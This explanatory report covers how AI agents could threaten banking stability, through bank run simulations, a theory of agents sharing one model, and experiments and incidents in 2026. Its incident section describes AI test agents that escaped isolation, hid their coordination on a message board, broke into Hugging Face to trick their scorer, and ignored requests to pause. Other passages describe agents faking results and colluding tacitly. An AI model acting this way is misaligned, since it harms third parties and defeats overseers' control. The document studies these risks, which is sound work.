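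They concluded that banks had enough cash and liquid assets to survive even a relatively extreme run of this kind. But the margin in the severe scenario is thin, at 78% against 75%, and custody banks, which hold securities for investors, have none. They could cover only about half of their institutional deposits.

The calculation also covers only one bank at a time. Duffie and Younger assumed that a bank could sell $100 billion of Treasury bonds a day without lowering the price. If all twelve banks tried this together, they would be selling up to $1.2 trillion a day in a market that normally traded several hundred billion. So the result depends much more on central bank lending in a run on all twelve than in a run on one.

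The run on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 makes a first-day withdrawal of 30% seem less far-fetched than it may have in 2019. Over two days, that run was faster than the severe scenario, although the bank was much weaker than the twelve banks.

Duffie and Younger's results conflict less with those of Eisenbach and colleagues than they appear to. Both studies used data from 2018, but Duffie and Younger counted bonds as well as reserves and assumed that the bank could still send money, whereas Eisenbach and colleagues counted only reserves and assumed that the attacked bank could send nothing. The same bank could therefore be impaired in Eisenbach and colleagues' study and able to meet withdrawals in Duffie and Younger's.

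A bank that can't make payments may also suffer less of a run, at least at first, since depositors have little reason to hurry when it can't pay anyone. The danger is greater at banks whose systems still work, because their customers can withdraw their money and may think their bank is next.

Duffie and Younger did not expect ample cash to keep payments flowing. Five banks originated more than 60% of the activity on the Automated Clearing House, the network that carries more than half of American non-cash payments. If one of the five failed, or firms were afraid to send money through it, ordinary business would slow however much cash the other banks had. Depositors might flee to money market funds, which invest in safe short-term debt and aren't designed for paying wages.

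To deal with this, they suggested an emergency payment bank that would stay closed in normal times. It would hold only reserves at the Federal Reserve, and banks and large funds could use it to pay each other in a crisis. Because a perfectly safe place to put money could attract even more withdrawals from ordinary banks, they proposed limiting balances and paying no interest.

### A shared AI model as a common shock

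In all these simulations, the number of banks hit is an assumption. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why AI might raise that number. Nagaraj and Lee work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, and their monograph is preliminary. It considers a population of AI agents built on one foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that many companies adapt to their own uses.

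They begin with a single agent and borrow a formula from bank lending. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the chance of default, times the share lost in a default, times the amount lent. An agent's expected harm is the chance of a harmful action, times its severity, times how much the agent can reach. If an agent handles $200 million of business and has a 1% chance each year of ruining half of it, the expected harm is $1 million a year.

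Banks normally manage this sort of risk by spreading it. Adding more agents makes the total more predictable if they fail for unrelated reasons, but not if they all fail because of one flaw in the model they share. Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, the average result in the worst cases, as their measure. The following table uses illustrative numbers to show how it behaves when each agent has a 1% chance of failing in a year.

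| Agents | Average share failing per year | Average share failing in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100, with unrelated flaws | 1% | 4.4% |
| 10,000, with unrelated flaws | 1% | 1.3% |
| Any number, with one shared flaw | 1% | 100% |
| Any number, split evenly between two unrelated models | 1% | about 50% |

An inspector who looked only at the average would see no difference between the rows. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of the third row's result. When agents share a model, the worst-case loss can't fall below a certain level, however many agents there are. Back-up agents don't help if they run on the same model, but adding a second model does, although at least one of the two then fails almost twice as often as a single model would.

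Real agents would seldom all fail at once, because banks give them different instructions and permissions. A flaw that lets one agent approve false payments may be harmless in another that only drafts letters. The floor would therefore be lower than 100%, but adding more agents would still not reduce it.

The second chapter also deals with agents that affect each other. A fault can spread through most of the population if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. If the average is 0.8, one initial case leads to about five in all. Separating agents into groups with few connections keeps the average down. Using varied systems also helps, because a method that works on one agent then fails on the next.

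Separation may be less effective if agents trust each other's messages. A compromised agent could persuade others to act wrongly without breaking into them. Nagaraj and Lee show that if persuasion can spread on its own, cutting the technical links no longer limits the outbreak. Agents that defer more to their peers under stress would also tend to fail together, even without a shared flaw.

#### When somebody chooses the target

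Nobody chooses the timing of an accident, such as a bad software update. In the fifth chapter, Nagaraj and Lee treat such an accident as the same common shock as before. An attacker, however, can choose the time, target and method, which would otherwise be left to chance.

A widely used model is then an attractive target. Suppose that finding a flaw costs an attacker $10 million and that each agent it opens up is worth $100,000. The attack would lose $5 million if 50 agents used the model, but make a profit of $90 million if 1,000 did. This is why, in their theory, the worst-case loss can rise as more firms adopt the same model. The theory assumes that the attacker's gain grows in proportion to the number of agents while the cost of the attack stays fixed. The second assumption fails if banks protect their agents in very different ways, because an attacker then has to do new work at each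 bank.

Better detection may also lead an attacker with a fixed amount of effort to put less of it into actions that defenders can catch and reverse, and more into those they can't. Each bank pays the full cost of its own precautions, but other banks get part of the benefit, so banks left to themselves will do too little. Nagaraj and Lee see this as an argument for regulation.

Their account leaves open exactly where a rogue AI belongs. It would resemble the accident if it struck at random and the attacker if it waited for the right moment. But it might already be inside many banks, as a tool they had bought.

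#### What monitoring can't undo

According to the monograph, no amount of monitoring reduces the risk of an irreversible event. If such an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance over ten years is about 18%, however much monitoring there is. Monitoring might reduce other kinds of harm, but in this theory only measures taken in advance, such as removing an agent's ability to perform the action, can lower this risk.

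This result follows largely from the assumptions. Nagaraj and Lee assume that review can't intercept the irreversible action, and that monitoring doesn't affect when an agent commits to it. Whether those assumptions hold at a bank depends on how the bank works. Fedwire payments are legally final once sent, so an alarm a second later is too late. But a bank can hold every large payment until a person approves it, which is arguably prevention rather than monitoring. The theory therefore gives good reason to put controls before the payment, but less reason to think that controls don't work.

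Nagaraj and Lee also don't estimate the danger. They call their parameters illustrative and describe calibration to real data as an unsolved problem. They show how risk would behave if banks gave shared models power over important actions, but they don't measure how many banks have done so. That number matters because the common flaw can't stop payments at a bank whose agents only summarise documents, even though the bank is exposed to it.

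### What the calculations leave out

Recovery time is probably the most important unknown, and most of the simulations simply assume a value for it. Eisenbach and colleagues set it at one to five days. Duffie and Younger noted in 2019 that the international standard of recovery within two hours was still an aspiration for most payment systems. An attacker who kept returning could delay recovery well beyond five days, and nobody has calculated the effects of an outage that long.

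Leaving out public support has the opposite effect. The estimated shortages unrealistically assume that the central bank does nothing. If it could lend to the banks that were short of money, a stoppage at one large bank would probably be manageable for several days. It would be harder to manage if the attack also prevented banks from borrowing, or if the central bank couldn't trust the banks' figures.

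Corrupted records are worse than a stoppage, partly because lending cash to a bank doesn't establish what each of its customers owns. The simulations handle this case only roughly. Eisenbach and colleagues considered what would happen if one day's missing payments were never made and became losses. For 95% of the impaired banks, the loss would be no more than 37% of their core capital, which is mainly shareholders' equity, so most would remain solvent. But this estimate covers only one attacked bank and one day, and it assumes that the missing amount can be determined.

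Researchers have also studied the worst cases separately. The supplier simulation and the five-day simulations leave out hoarding. Nobody has simulated everything together, with several banks offline for a week during a market panic while the others hoard cash. The total could be much larger than any figure above, or central bank lending could keep it small. In a paper on systemic cyber risk, Forscey, Bateman and colleagues judged such models still too crude to support confident conclusions, and that seems right for any claim about a combined attack.

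None of this work estimates the lost output in a recession that an attack might cause. That would require knowing which firms could wait for their missing payments and for how long. Eisenbach and colleagues could usually distinguish a customer's payment from a transfer between banks, but they could not tell whether the customer was paying its staff or buying an office building.

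## Experiments: how AI agents behave in simulated runs and markets

Bank customers normally have to order each transfer, but an AI agent could move their money on its own. In November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that customers' agents might spot a better interest rate elsewhere, or a sign of trouble at the bank, and move the money at once. If many customers used similar agents, a bank run might take only minutes, leaving too little time for banks to raise cash or for regulators to step in. Barr was speaking for himself, not the Federal Reserve, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026).

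The speed of withdrawals matters as much as the amount. The example bank from earlier has 10 in cash and 20 in government bonds. If agents withdraw 12 over a week, the bank sells some bonds and pays everyone. If they withdraw 12 in ten minutes, it can't sell bonds in time and needs a loan of 2 that afternoon. If the agents instead moved their deposits at different times in search of a better rate, the bank would slowly lose cheap deposits.

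A lot depends on whether AI agents would act together. Researchers have started to test this by having them play depositors, investors and traders in simple games.

### A fund that rewards leaving early

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, used a game about an investment fund. The game works much like a bank run, because investors who leave early get the full price of their shares and those who stay bear the cost.

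Fifty investors each hold one share in a fund. Twenty never leave, and the other thirty choose whether to leave or stay. Anyone who leaves gets 1. If nobody leaves, each investor gets twice the fund's "strength", which the researchers varied from 0.4 to 1. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay each leaver 1, so each departure leaves less for those who stay. At a strength of 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.20 if everybody else stays, but only 0.79 if the other 29 who can leave do so. Staying is the better choice as long as fewer than 20 others leave.

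When the strength is below 0.5, the best choice is to leave, regardless of what the others do. From a little above 0.75 upward, the best choice is to stay. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do, and there are two equilibria, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs.

The researchers tested two kinds of AI agents in this game. One kind, Q-learning agents, start without knowing the rules and learn by trial and error. Each agent keeps a score for leaving and a score for staying at every level of strength. It usually picks the action with the higher score, but sometimes experiments. After each round, the score of the chosen action moves a tenth of the way towards the payoff the agent just received. The agents played half a million rounds, experimenting less over time. Traders already use programs of this type.

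The other agents were language models. The thirty investors were separate copies of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each copy received the rules in writing and made one decision without practice.

| What investors know | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's exact strength | All leave below 0.56 and all stay above it | All leave below 0.5, all stay above about 0.75, and they split in between |
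| The exact strength, but the fund may default and pay nothing | All leave up to about 0.85 | Almost the same as without defaults |
| Only a rough estimate, slightly different for each investor | More leave than theory predicts, but often not all | Close to theory, with the change near 0.57 |

In the first setting, the Q-learning agents behaved as if each of the others was equally likely to stay or leave. They were predictable, and stayed in the fund over most of the range where a run was possible. The copies of R1 were harder to predict. At a strength of 0.55, some reasoned that everyone would settle on the outcome that was best for the group, so they stayed. Others assumed the worst, or gave each possibility an equal chance, and left. All thirty copies had the same prompt, and the researchers had turned the model's randomness down to zero, but tiny numerical differences each time the model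 ran still produced opposite decisions.

This complicates the worry about many firms sharing one AI model. Copies of one model may disagree when a decision depends on guessing what others will do, though all thirty copies found the answer wherever the game had a clear one. Nagaraj and Lee's theory, in which a shared flaw makes every agent fail together, still applies where the model has a definite wrong answer.

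### Why the trial-and-error agents ran from sound funds

In the second setting, the fund paid an investor who stayed either the full return of 2 or nothing, and the fund's strength was the probability that it paid. The average return from staying was the same as before, so in theory the agents' behavior should not have changed. The language models' choices were consistent with this. The most alarming result, though, was that the Q-learning agents abandoned funds so strong that staying was the better choice even if all the others left.

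Their scoring rule explains it. At a strength of 0.8, if everybody stays, the fund pays 2 four times out of five, or 1.6 on average. If an agent's score for staying is 1.6, one default cuts it to 1.44, and five in a row cut it to 0.94. That is less than the 1 that leaving always pays, so the agent leaves. The chance of five defaults in a row is only about one in 3,000, but the agent plays thousands of rounds. After it has switched, it rarely tries staying again, so it doesn't discover its mistake. Each agent that leaves also lowers the payoff of those who stay, which pushes their scores down too.

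Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones as well. In a variation where all the investors could leave and the fund paid them in order of arrival until its money ran out, the agents fled funds with a strength of up to about 0.95. Slower learning delayed the effect but did not prevent it.

The size of the loss strongly affected the agents' decisions. When a defaulting fund repaid 75% of the money invested instead of nothing, with the same average return, the agents stopped leaving in cases where staying was always the better choice. Creditors of failed American banks have historically recovered about the same share, so assuming a total loss is probably wrong for most depositors, especially insured ones.

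Another reason not to treat this result as a forecast about bank customers is that the assistants Barr described, which act for ordinary people, are more likely to be language models than Q-learning programs. The finding is more relevant to professional funds that train their own trading programs, but only if the training includes many defaults and too little experimenting afterwards.

The third setting is the closest to real life, since nobody knows exactly how sound a bank is. The copies of R1 now all reasoned the same way: each assumed that the others would leave if their own estimates fell below some cutoff, and calculated that cutoff. At a strength of 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed, and they split only because their estimates differed. This behaviour is orderly but not especially safe, because the theory they followed still leads to some needless withdrawals at strengths between 0.5 and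 about 0.57. That range widens when the fund's assets are harder to sell.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When the researchers removed all mention of funds and money and called the choices A and B, more copies chose the equivalent of staying. They suspect that the training that makes language models agreeable to people also makes them cautious when a question is about money.

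### Language models as depositors

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to simulate the events of March 2023. The model played fifty depositors at each of three banks: Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a typical regional bank. In every round, each depositor received the bank's figures, the share of customers who had withdrawn in the previous round, and posts from other depositors in the same social network. The depositor then chose whether to withdraw and could write a post.

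Silicon Valley Bank failed first, after losing 30% of its deposits. First Republic failed after losing 40%. The regional bank lost 6% and survived. The withdrawal rate was 81.3% for uninsured depositors and 34.5% for insured ones.

The banks failed in the same order as in reality, but this is weak evidence because the researchers built in much of that order. They scripted Silicon Valley Bank's decline, chose how large withdrawals had to be before regulators closed each bank, and made the regional bank much less exposed to bad news about the others.

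It is more useful to see what happened to First Republic when they switched off the links between depositors.

| Links between depositors | Share of runs in which First Republic failed |
|---|---:|
| None | 0% |
| Some people have accounts at both banks | 20% |
| The same, plus a social network within each bank | 65% |
| The same, plus news of one bank raising fears about the other | 85% |

Each figure comes from only twenty runs, so the difference between 65% and 85% could be partly luck. Still, the links clearly did much more damage together than separately. The news link also had a tipping point, a strength above which First Republic usually failed and below which it usually survived.

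When Rajan and Ruaño replaced the language model with a simple formula, they found the same tipping point and slightly fewer withdrawals. So the run came mainly from how depositors were connected, rather than from the language model. This partly weakens Barr's warning, because handing the decision to an AI agent doesn't by itself create a new kind of run, but it also supports the warning in part, since agents that all watched the same news feed would be very closely connected.

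The model in this experiment was also imitating people. An agent whose job is to look after a customer's money might act with less emotion. An insured depositor can lose little beyond a few days' access to the account, so an agent that weighed this properly might well leave the money where it was. In the experiment, the bank lost more than a third of its insured depositors, which is a lot for such a small risk.

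### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Agents can also act together for profit. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studied Q-learning programs that trade in a simulated market. Anand and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that such programs can learn to keep their profits above the competitive level without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion, and earlier experiments had found it among programs that set prices for competing sellers.

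Two traders can each make more money if both hold back. Suppose both know that a share priced at 50 is worth 60, and each share they buy raises the price by 0.4. If both buy 10, the price goes to 58 and each makes 20. If both buy only 5, it goes to 54 and each makes 30. Either could make 40 by buying 10 while the other bought 5, so the restraint should break down between competitors. Programs that play this game many thousands of times can still settle into buying less.

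Everyone else in the market is worse off, because the price stops at 54 when it should be closer to 60, which makes it a less accurate guide to what the share is worth. This harms the market gradually, without causing a crash or draining anybody's bank account. Supervisors would also struggle to prove collusion, because they usually look for messages between traders and would find none here.

Dou and his colleagues also found what they call "algorithmic stupidity", in which programs settle on strategies that don't fit the equilibrium economists would calculate. Anand and colleagues see a resemblance to their own agents, except that colluding traders gain from their mistake, while investors who flee a sound fund lose from theirs. A firm would therefore have little reason to look for the traders' error, though it would have good reason to correct the investors'.

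### Traders that ignore the crowd

One experiment found that AI could calm markets. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), Hansen and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System, tested AI for herding, which means following other traders and disregarding one's own information. Cipriani and Guarino had given the same test to financial professionals in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2009), so Hansen and Lee could compare AI with people.

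Each trader receives a private signal about whether an asset is worth 0 or 100. The signal is right 70% of the time. Traders also see the current price and what others have done so far. In one version, the price adjusts too slowly to trades, so following the crowd is sometimes most profitable. The first AI column shows averages over four language models from 2024 and 2025.

| Share of decisions | Professionals | AI, ordinary prompt | AI, told to decide optimally |
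|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Followed the private signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Followed the crowd | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Went against the crowd | 2.4% | 0% | 6.6% |

(In the remaining cases, traders mostly acted on only one of the two possible signals or did not trade.)

With an ordinary prompt, the AI agents did not herd at all, but their reasoning was flawed. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. The agent calculated that the asset was worth 70 if its own signal was good and 30 if it was bad, so it decided to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. This calculation ignored the evidence from the earlier trades. Given that evidence, the asset was worth 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so the agent should have bought in either case.

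That makes the calming effect fragile. Telling the agents to make optimal decisions raised their average expected payoff from 3.80 to 14.95, so a firm that wants profit has a strong reason to write the prompt that produces herding. This herding isn't always harmful, since it moves the price towards the true value when the crowd is right, but it moves the price further away when the crowd is wrong.

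A change of colours easily disrupted even the ordinary agents. When Hansen and Lee used green for good news and red for bad news, the agents followed their signals 98.5% of the time. With the colours swapped, this fell to 50.8%, and in a quarter of decisions the agents did the opposite of what the signals implied.

Other experiments with AI traders have produced conflicting results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that most language models kept prices close to the asset's real value, and that the bubbles that did form were weaker than those in human markets. The models also ended up with more similar portfolios than people do. By contrast, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found strong human-like biases in a market made up entirely of AI traders, though these traders acted on their own forecasts more consistently than people do. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial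 Market with Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models' loss aversion depended heavily on context, such as the price they had paid. These results suggest that AI models do not all trade in the same way, so a regulator would have to know which model a firm uses and what the firm has told it to do.

The calming result also doesn't transfer easily from markets to banks. A trader who ignores the crowd can still be right about what a share is worth, but a depositor who does the same can lose money even if they are right about the bank, because other people's withdrawals can bring it down.

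### How much carries over to real banks

The simulated groups were very small, with 30 investors, 50 depositors per bank and 32 traders, which affects the finding that language models are unpredictable. If each of 30 copies has a 40% chance of leaving, anything from 7 to 17 of them may go. With a million copies, the share would be almost exactly 40% if they decided independently, and a bank could plan for that. But large uninsured deposits belong to relatively few customers. Rajan and Ruaño cite payments data showing that a small number of large depositors drove the runs on 22 banks in March 2023, so the decisions of a few dozen companies' agents could matter more than those of a million households.

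No real money was at stake either, though this may matter less for machines than for people. When Hansen and Lee told the agents that each unit of profit was worth a million pounds, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell only from about 97% to 95%. The lack of real money probably matters more for the firms and customers behind the agents, who might require approval for large transfers if their own money were involved.

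The language models were all old by late-2026 standards. A newer model might take other traders into account without being told to, which would make it a better trader but more likely to herd. Hansen and Lee warn that their findings may not predict how later models behave.

In other ways the experiments make runs look worse than they would be in reality. The fund game has no central bank or deposit insurance. In Rajan and Ruaño's simulation, withdrawn money disappears instead of moving to another bank. Neither experiment includes a pause in withdrawals. Anand and colleagues recommend trading halts because halts work whatever kind of AI investors use, but they didn't test one.

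None of the experiments measures how fast a run would be. The language models in the fund game decided only once. Each round in the depositor simulation represents about four hours, and the bank could pay out at most 10% of its deposits per round. Barr's claim that a run could take minutes therefore depends on how quickly software can send a payment, and on how many customers let it do so without asking them first. The experiments do provide evidence about whether agents would withdraw together, and suggest that this depends on the agents' design, the wording of their instructions and the news they share.

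### Agents with no wish to cause a crash

Every agent in these experiments was trying to do well for itself or to imitate an ordinary depositor. None was trying to bring down the fund or the bank, so the results provide very little evidence about how an attacker would behave.

Some of them do suggest what an attacker might exploit. In the fund game, each copy of R1 left the fund if its private estimate of the fund's strength was below about 0.57. If somebody could lower every estimate by 0.05, most of the copies would leave a fund with a strength of 0.6, each reasoning correctly from a false figure. In the other simulation, depositors read each other's posts, and a few well-connected accounts reached a large part of the network. Nobody has published a version of either experiment in which one participant lies on purpose. Researchers could fairly easily add a lying participant and count how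 many honest agents follow it, and the same test could include a bank or a central bank that responds.

The agents were also limited to leaving or staying, buying or selling, and in one case writing a post. They had no way to break into the fund's computers or to keep trading after their owners had told them to stop. Experiments of this kind therefore cannot show whether AI systems go beyond their instructions.

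## Incidents: what AI systems have done outside their instructions

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests without being told to. No such incident had affected a bank by the third week of November, according to banking sources in Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. That autumn, however, customers' AI assistants logged in to bank accounts without the banks' approval, and thieves who probably used AI tools stole bank customers' data in South Korea.

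### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a practice program and find a hidden answer. OpenAI had left off some of its public products' safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the following sequence of events, which began during training two months earlier.

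| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for each other and reached the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed some of this |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also wiped the messages, and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 10–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face and spread across its servers | |
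| 13–19 July | Gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | | OpenAI followed up a security alert, found the cause and announced it |

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or services.

OpenAI took eleven days to notice what the agents had been doing since 8 July. The managers who handled the failure early that month didn't know about the message board, though colleagues had seen signs of it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

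Hugging Face had already closed at least one way in by then. When OpenAI asked to have the agents' login details cancelled, it learned that they no longer worked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI stopped the tests, isolated the model that was mainly responsible and delayed other training.

Two outside groups examined about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and written: METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*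 (2026).

The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most had already found the hidden answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would reject it. They were wrong, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Impossible tasks seem to have been part of the cause. About a fifth of the tasks (198) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. An agent at a bank could get stuck in a similar way, for instance if it were asked to reconcile two sets of records that can't be reconciled. Even if it had no aim of harming the bank, it could start looking for passwords it shouldn't have.

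This was clearly a case of rogue AI. Nobody at OpenAI had authorised an attack on Hugging Face, and one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised. Another agent paused over whether to run unauthorised code there, and a third then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not reliably distrust goals from other agents. Nagaraj and Lee's theory allows for this kind of spread by persuasion. At a bank, it could cause agents with separate tasks and passwords to fail together.

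However, the group was badly organised and didn't much resemble the patient attacker in Danielsson's account. Agents got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

OpenAI asked the two outside groups to investigate only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The groups did not check OpenAI's own report or try to establish how far the break-in went, so evidence about the extent of the damage comes mainly from the companies involved.

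### Other break-ins by AI agents

OpenAI's agents also gained access to an Australian government website with health insurance statistics, according to ČT24's *Banky se obávají AI agentů. I svých vlastních*. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Google has confirmed that its Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a security test in May.

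An AI agent that gains unauthorised access has not necessarily gone rogue. If a tester mistakenly gives it a real company's address instead of a practice computer's, the agent is following its instructions when it attacks the company. It has gone rogue if it is given the right address but looks for other targets anyway. Each of these cases could involve tester error, rogue behaviour or both. None of them looks like misuse, because the developers were not trying to harm anyone.

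The Australian government complained that OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about the incident, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers suspected of using AI agents for cyberattacks on South Korean banks*. A similar delay could be very damaging for a bank. If an agent had been able to alter the bank's records for 84 days, the last back-up copy that staff could fully trust would be almost three months old.

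METR has counted 44 cases in which large AI companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These cases make the July attack hard to dismiss as a freak event. But the count can't be used to estimate how often agents break into systems, because it mixes break-ins with faked results and omits the number of tasks that went normally.

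### Customers' agents in bank accounts

In October, *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) reported that large American banks had found outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. In most cases, the customers had given the agents their passwords. This broke the banks' rules, but it was neither rogue AI nor misuse, because the customers wanted the agents there.

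In other, less clear cases, agents appeared to do things their users had not asked for. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* gives the example of an agent calling a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. This would be a minor case of rogue AI if the customer would have objected. It could also be an error, if the agent misunderstood a vague instruction.

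The evidence for these cases is thin. It comes from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Mills herself told CBS that the agents were not hacking or emptying accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to treating customer-authorised agents as cyberattacks.

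In a second article, *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*, Mills (2026) reported that banks had seen no rogue agent or hack affecting customers' money. Many banks admit they can't always tell whether an agent is following its user's instructions, so they probably can't count the agents that aren't. The claim about money is more convincing, because customers tend to notice missing money.

There also seem to be few of these agents so far. The broker Charles Schwab was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Twenty a week is about a thousand a year, far too few to cause the kind of run Barr described. The true number may be higher, since Schwab can't block an agent it mistakes for a person.

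Several banks now refuse to let outside agents move money but allow approved services to read balances. An agent with read-only access could notice a better interest rate elsewhere, but the customer would still have to make the transfer. While it lasts, this restriction is a fairly strong protection against sudden withdrawals by agents, but bank executives expect customers to want agents that can do more.

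### The thefts in South Korea

A series of thefts from South Korean financial firms came to light on 30 September. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) calls them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. By 28 October the attacks had reached at least 20 firms, according to The Korea Times' *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (2026).

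Hackers stole data on 43,246 customers of Yegaram Savings Bank, 38,490 of the broker Daishin and 25,729 of Shinhan Bank, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange*. The data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. The Straits Times' *AI tools suspected in South Korea’s Shinhan Bank hack, Yonhap says* reports that an earlier breach at Lotte Card exposed data on nearly 3 million customers, so these numbers are not large by South Korean standards.

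The thefts are a case of misuse. Someone stole data, apparently with AI tools, and there is no sign that the tools did anything the thief didn't want. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike identified a possible Chinese-speaking attacker who was after money, but that police had not decided whether one person or a group was responsible. The later attacks may not all have had the same source.

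AI's part in the thefts is likely but not proven. Investigators found traces of an AI tool, made for testing computer defences, on a server that the thieves had probably used. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, said that human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. But according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*, the authorities had not established by early October that AI carried out the attacks.

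The thieves got in through systems that served loan agents, contractors and staff. The chairman of South Korea's Financial Services Commission said there was no indication that the thieves had taken data that could be used directly to make unauthorised payments. Daishin found no sign that anyone had compromised its core systems, and the cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb said the same of its trading systems.

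This could mean that the core systems were well defended, or just that nobody attacked them. The second seems more likely for the first wave of thefts, because the attackers kept looking for easier ways in and did not try to enter the banks' core networks directly, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). Customer data can be sold, so a thief who finds it in a loan agent's system has no reason to attack the payment system as well. The thefts are therefore weak evidence that the core defences would hold against somebody who wanted to stop payments.

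These breaches are better evidence that an attacker can reach many firms within weeks, which matters because the contagion models' results depend heavily on how many banks suffer the first loss. Three of the affected banks had together spent about $92 million on information security the year before. In an emergency check two weeks before Daishin and Bithumb reported their breaches, most South Korean financial firms had rated their own defences as adequate.

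### An outage and a supplier attack in November

On 16 November a software error slowed transactions at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank. Some customers couldn't see their accounts, withdraw money or complete payments. The error disrupted ordinary banking more than any of the AI incidents did. An FBI official traced it to a software release earlier that day, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, and transactions were back to normal by the evening.

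Customers of other banks also noticed delays, but only when dealing with Chase, according to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*. This fits the simulations by Eisenbach and colleagues, but it is an easy test because the payments were hours late, not days.

Three days later, Visa, Mastercard and JPMorgan said that an attack on a company serving financial institutions might have exposed customer information (Miller, 2026, *J.P. Morgan, Visa, Mastercard say third-party vendors targeted in cyberattack*). Nobody has established that the attackers used AI, but if they did, this was misuse.

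### From a break-in to a banking crisis

In these cases, banks and authorities have not reported any AI system, or any thief using one, entering a core banking or payment system or moving customers' money without permission. Several things would have to go wrong before a break-in like the one at Hugging Face became a banking crisis.

| Step | Closest event in 2026 | Support for the step |
|---|---|---|
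| An agent breaks into an organisation against its developer's wishes | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Strong |
| It reaches critical systems at several banks | Thieves reached 20 South Korean financial firms, apparently with AI tools, but not their core systems | Partial |
| It does lasting damage | OpenAI's agents gained administrator access but mostly looked for information | Weak |
| Recovery fails | OpenAI's agents got round a repair on the day it was finished | Partial, and only outside finance |
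| Distress spreads to other banks | Chase's outage delayed some payments at other banks for a few hours | None |

The chance that a break-in leads to a crisis depends on all the later steps. If each of the last four steps had a one in ten chance of following from the one before, one break-in in 10,000 would lead to a crisis. If each had an even chance, one in 16 would. We can't tell from the incidents of 2026 which is closer to the truth, because no agent is known to have reached the later steps at a bank.

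The early steps also affect the later ones. Damage to a bank's records makes recovery harder, and a slow recovery gives depositors and lenders more time to worry about other banks. So an attack that succeeded at the early steps might be much more likely than average to succeed at the rest.

The lack of lasting damage at Hugging Face is only mildly reassuring. OpenAI's agents were looking for information about a test, and destroying other people's data would not have helped them. Administrator access normally allows deleting or changing data as well as reading it, but it's unclear whether the agents could have caused damage that Hugging Face couldn't repair.

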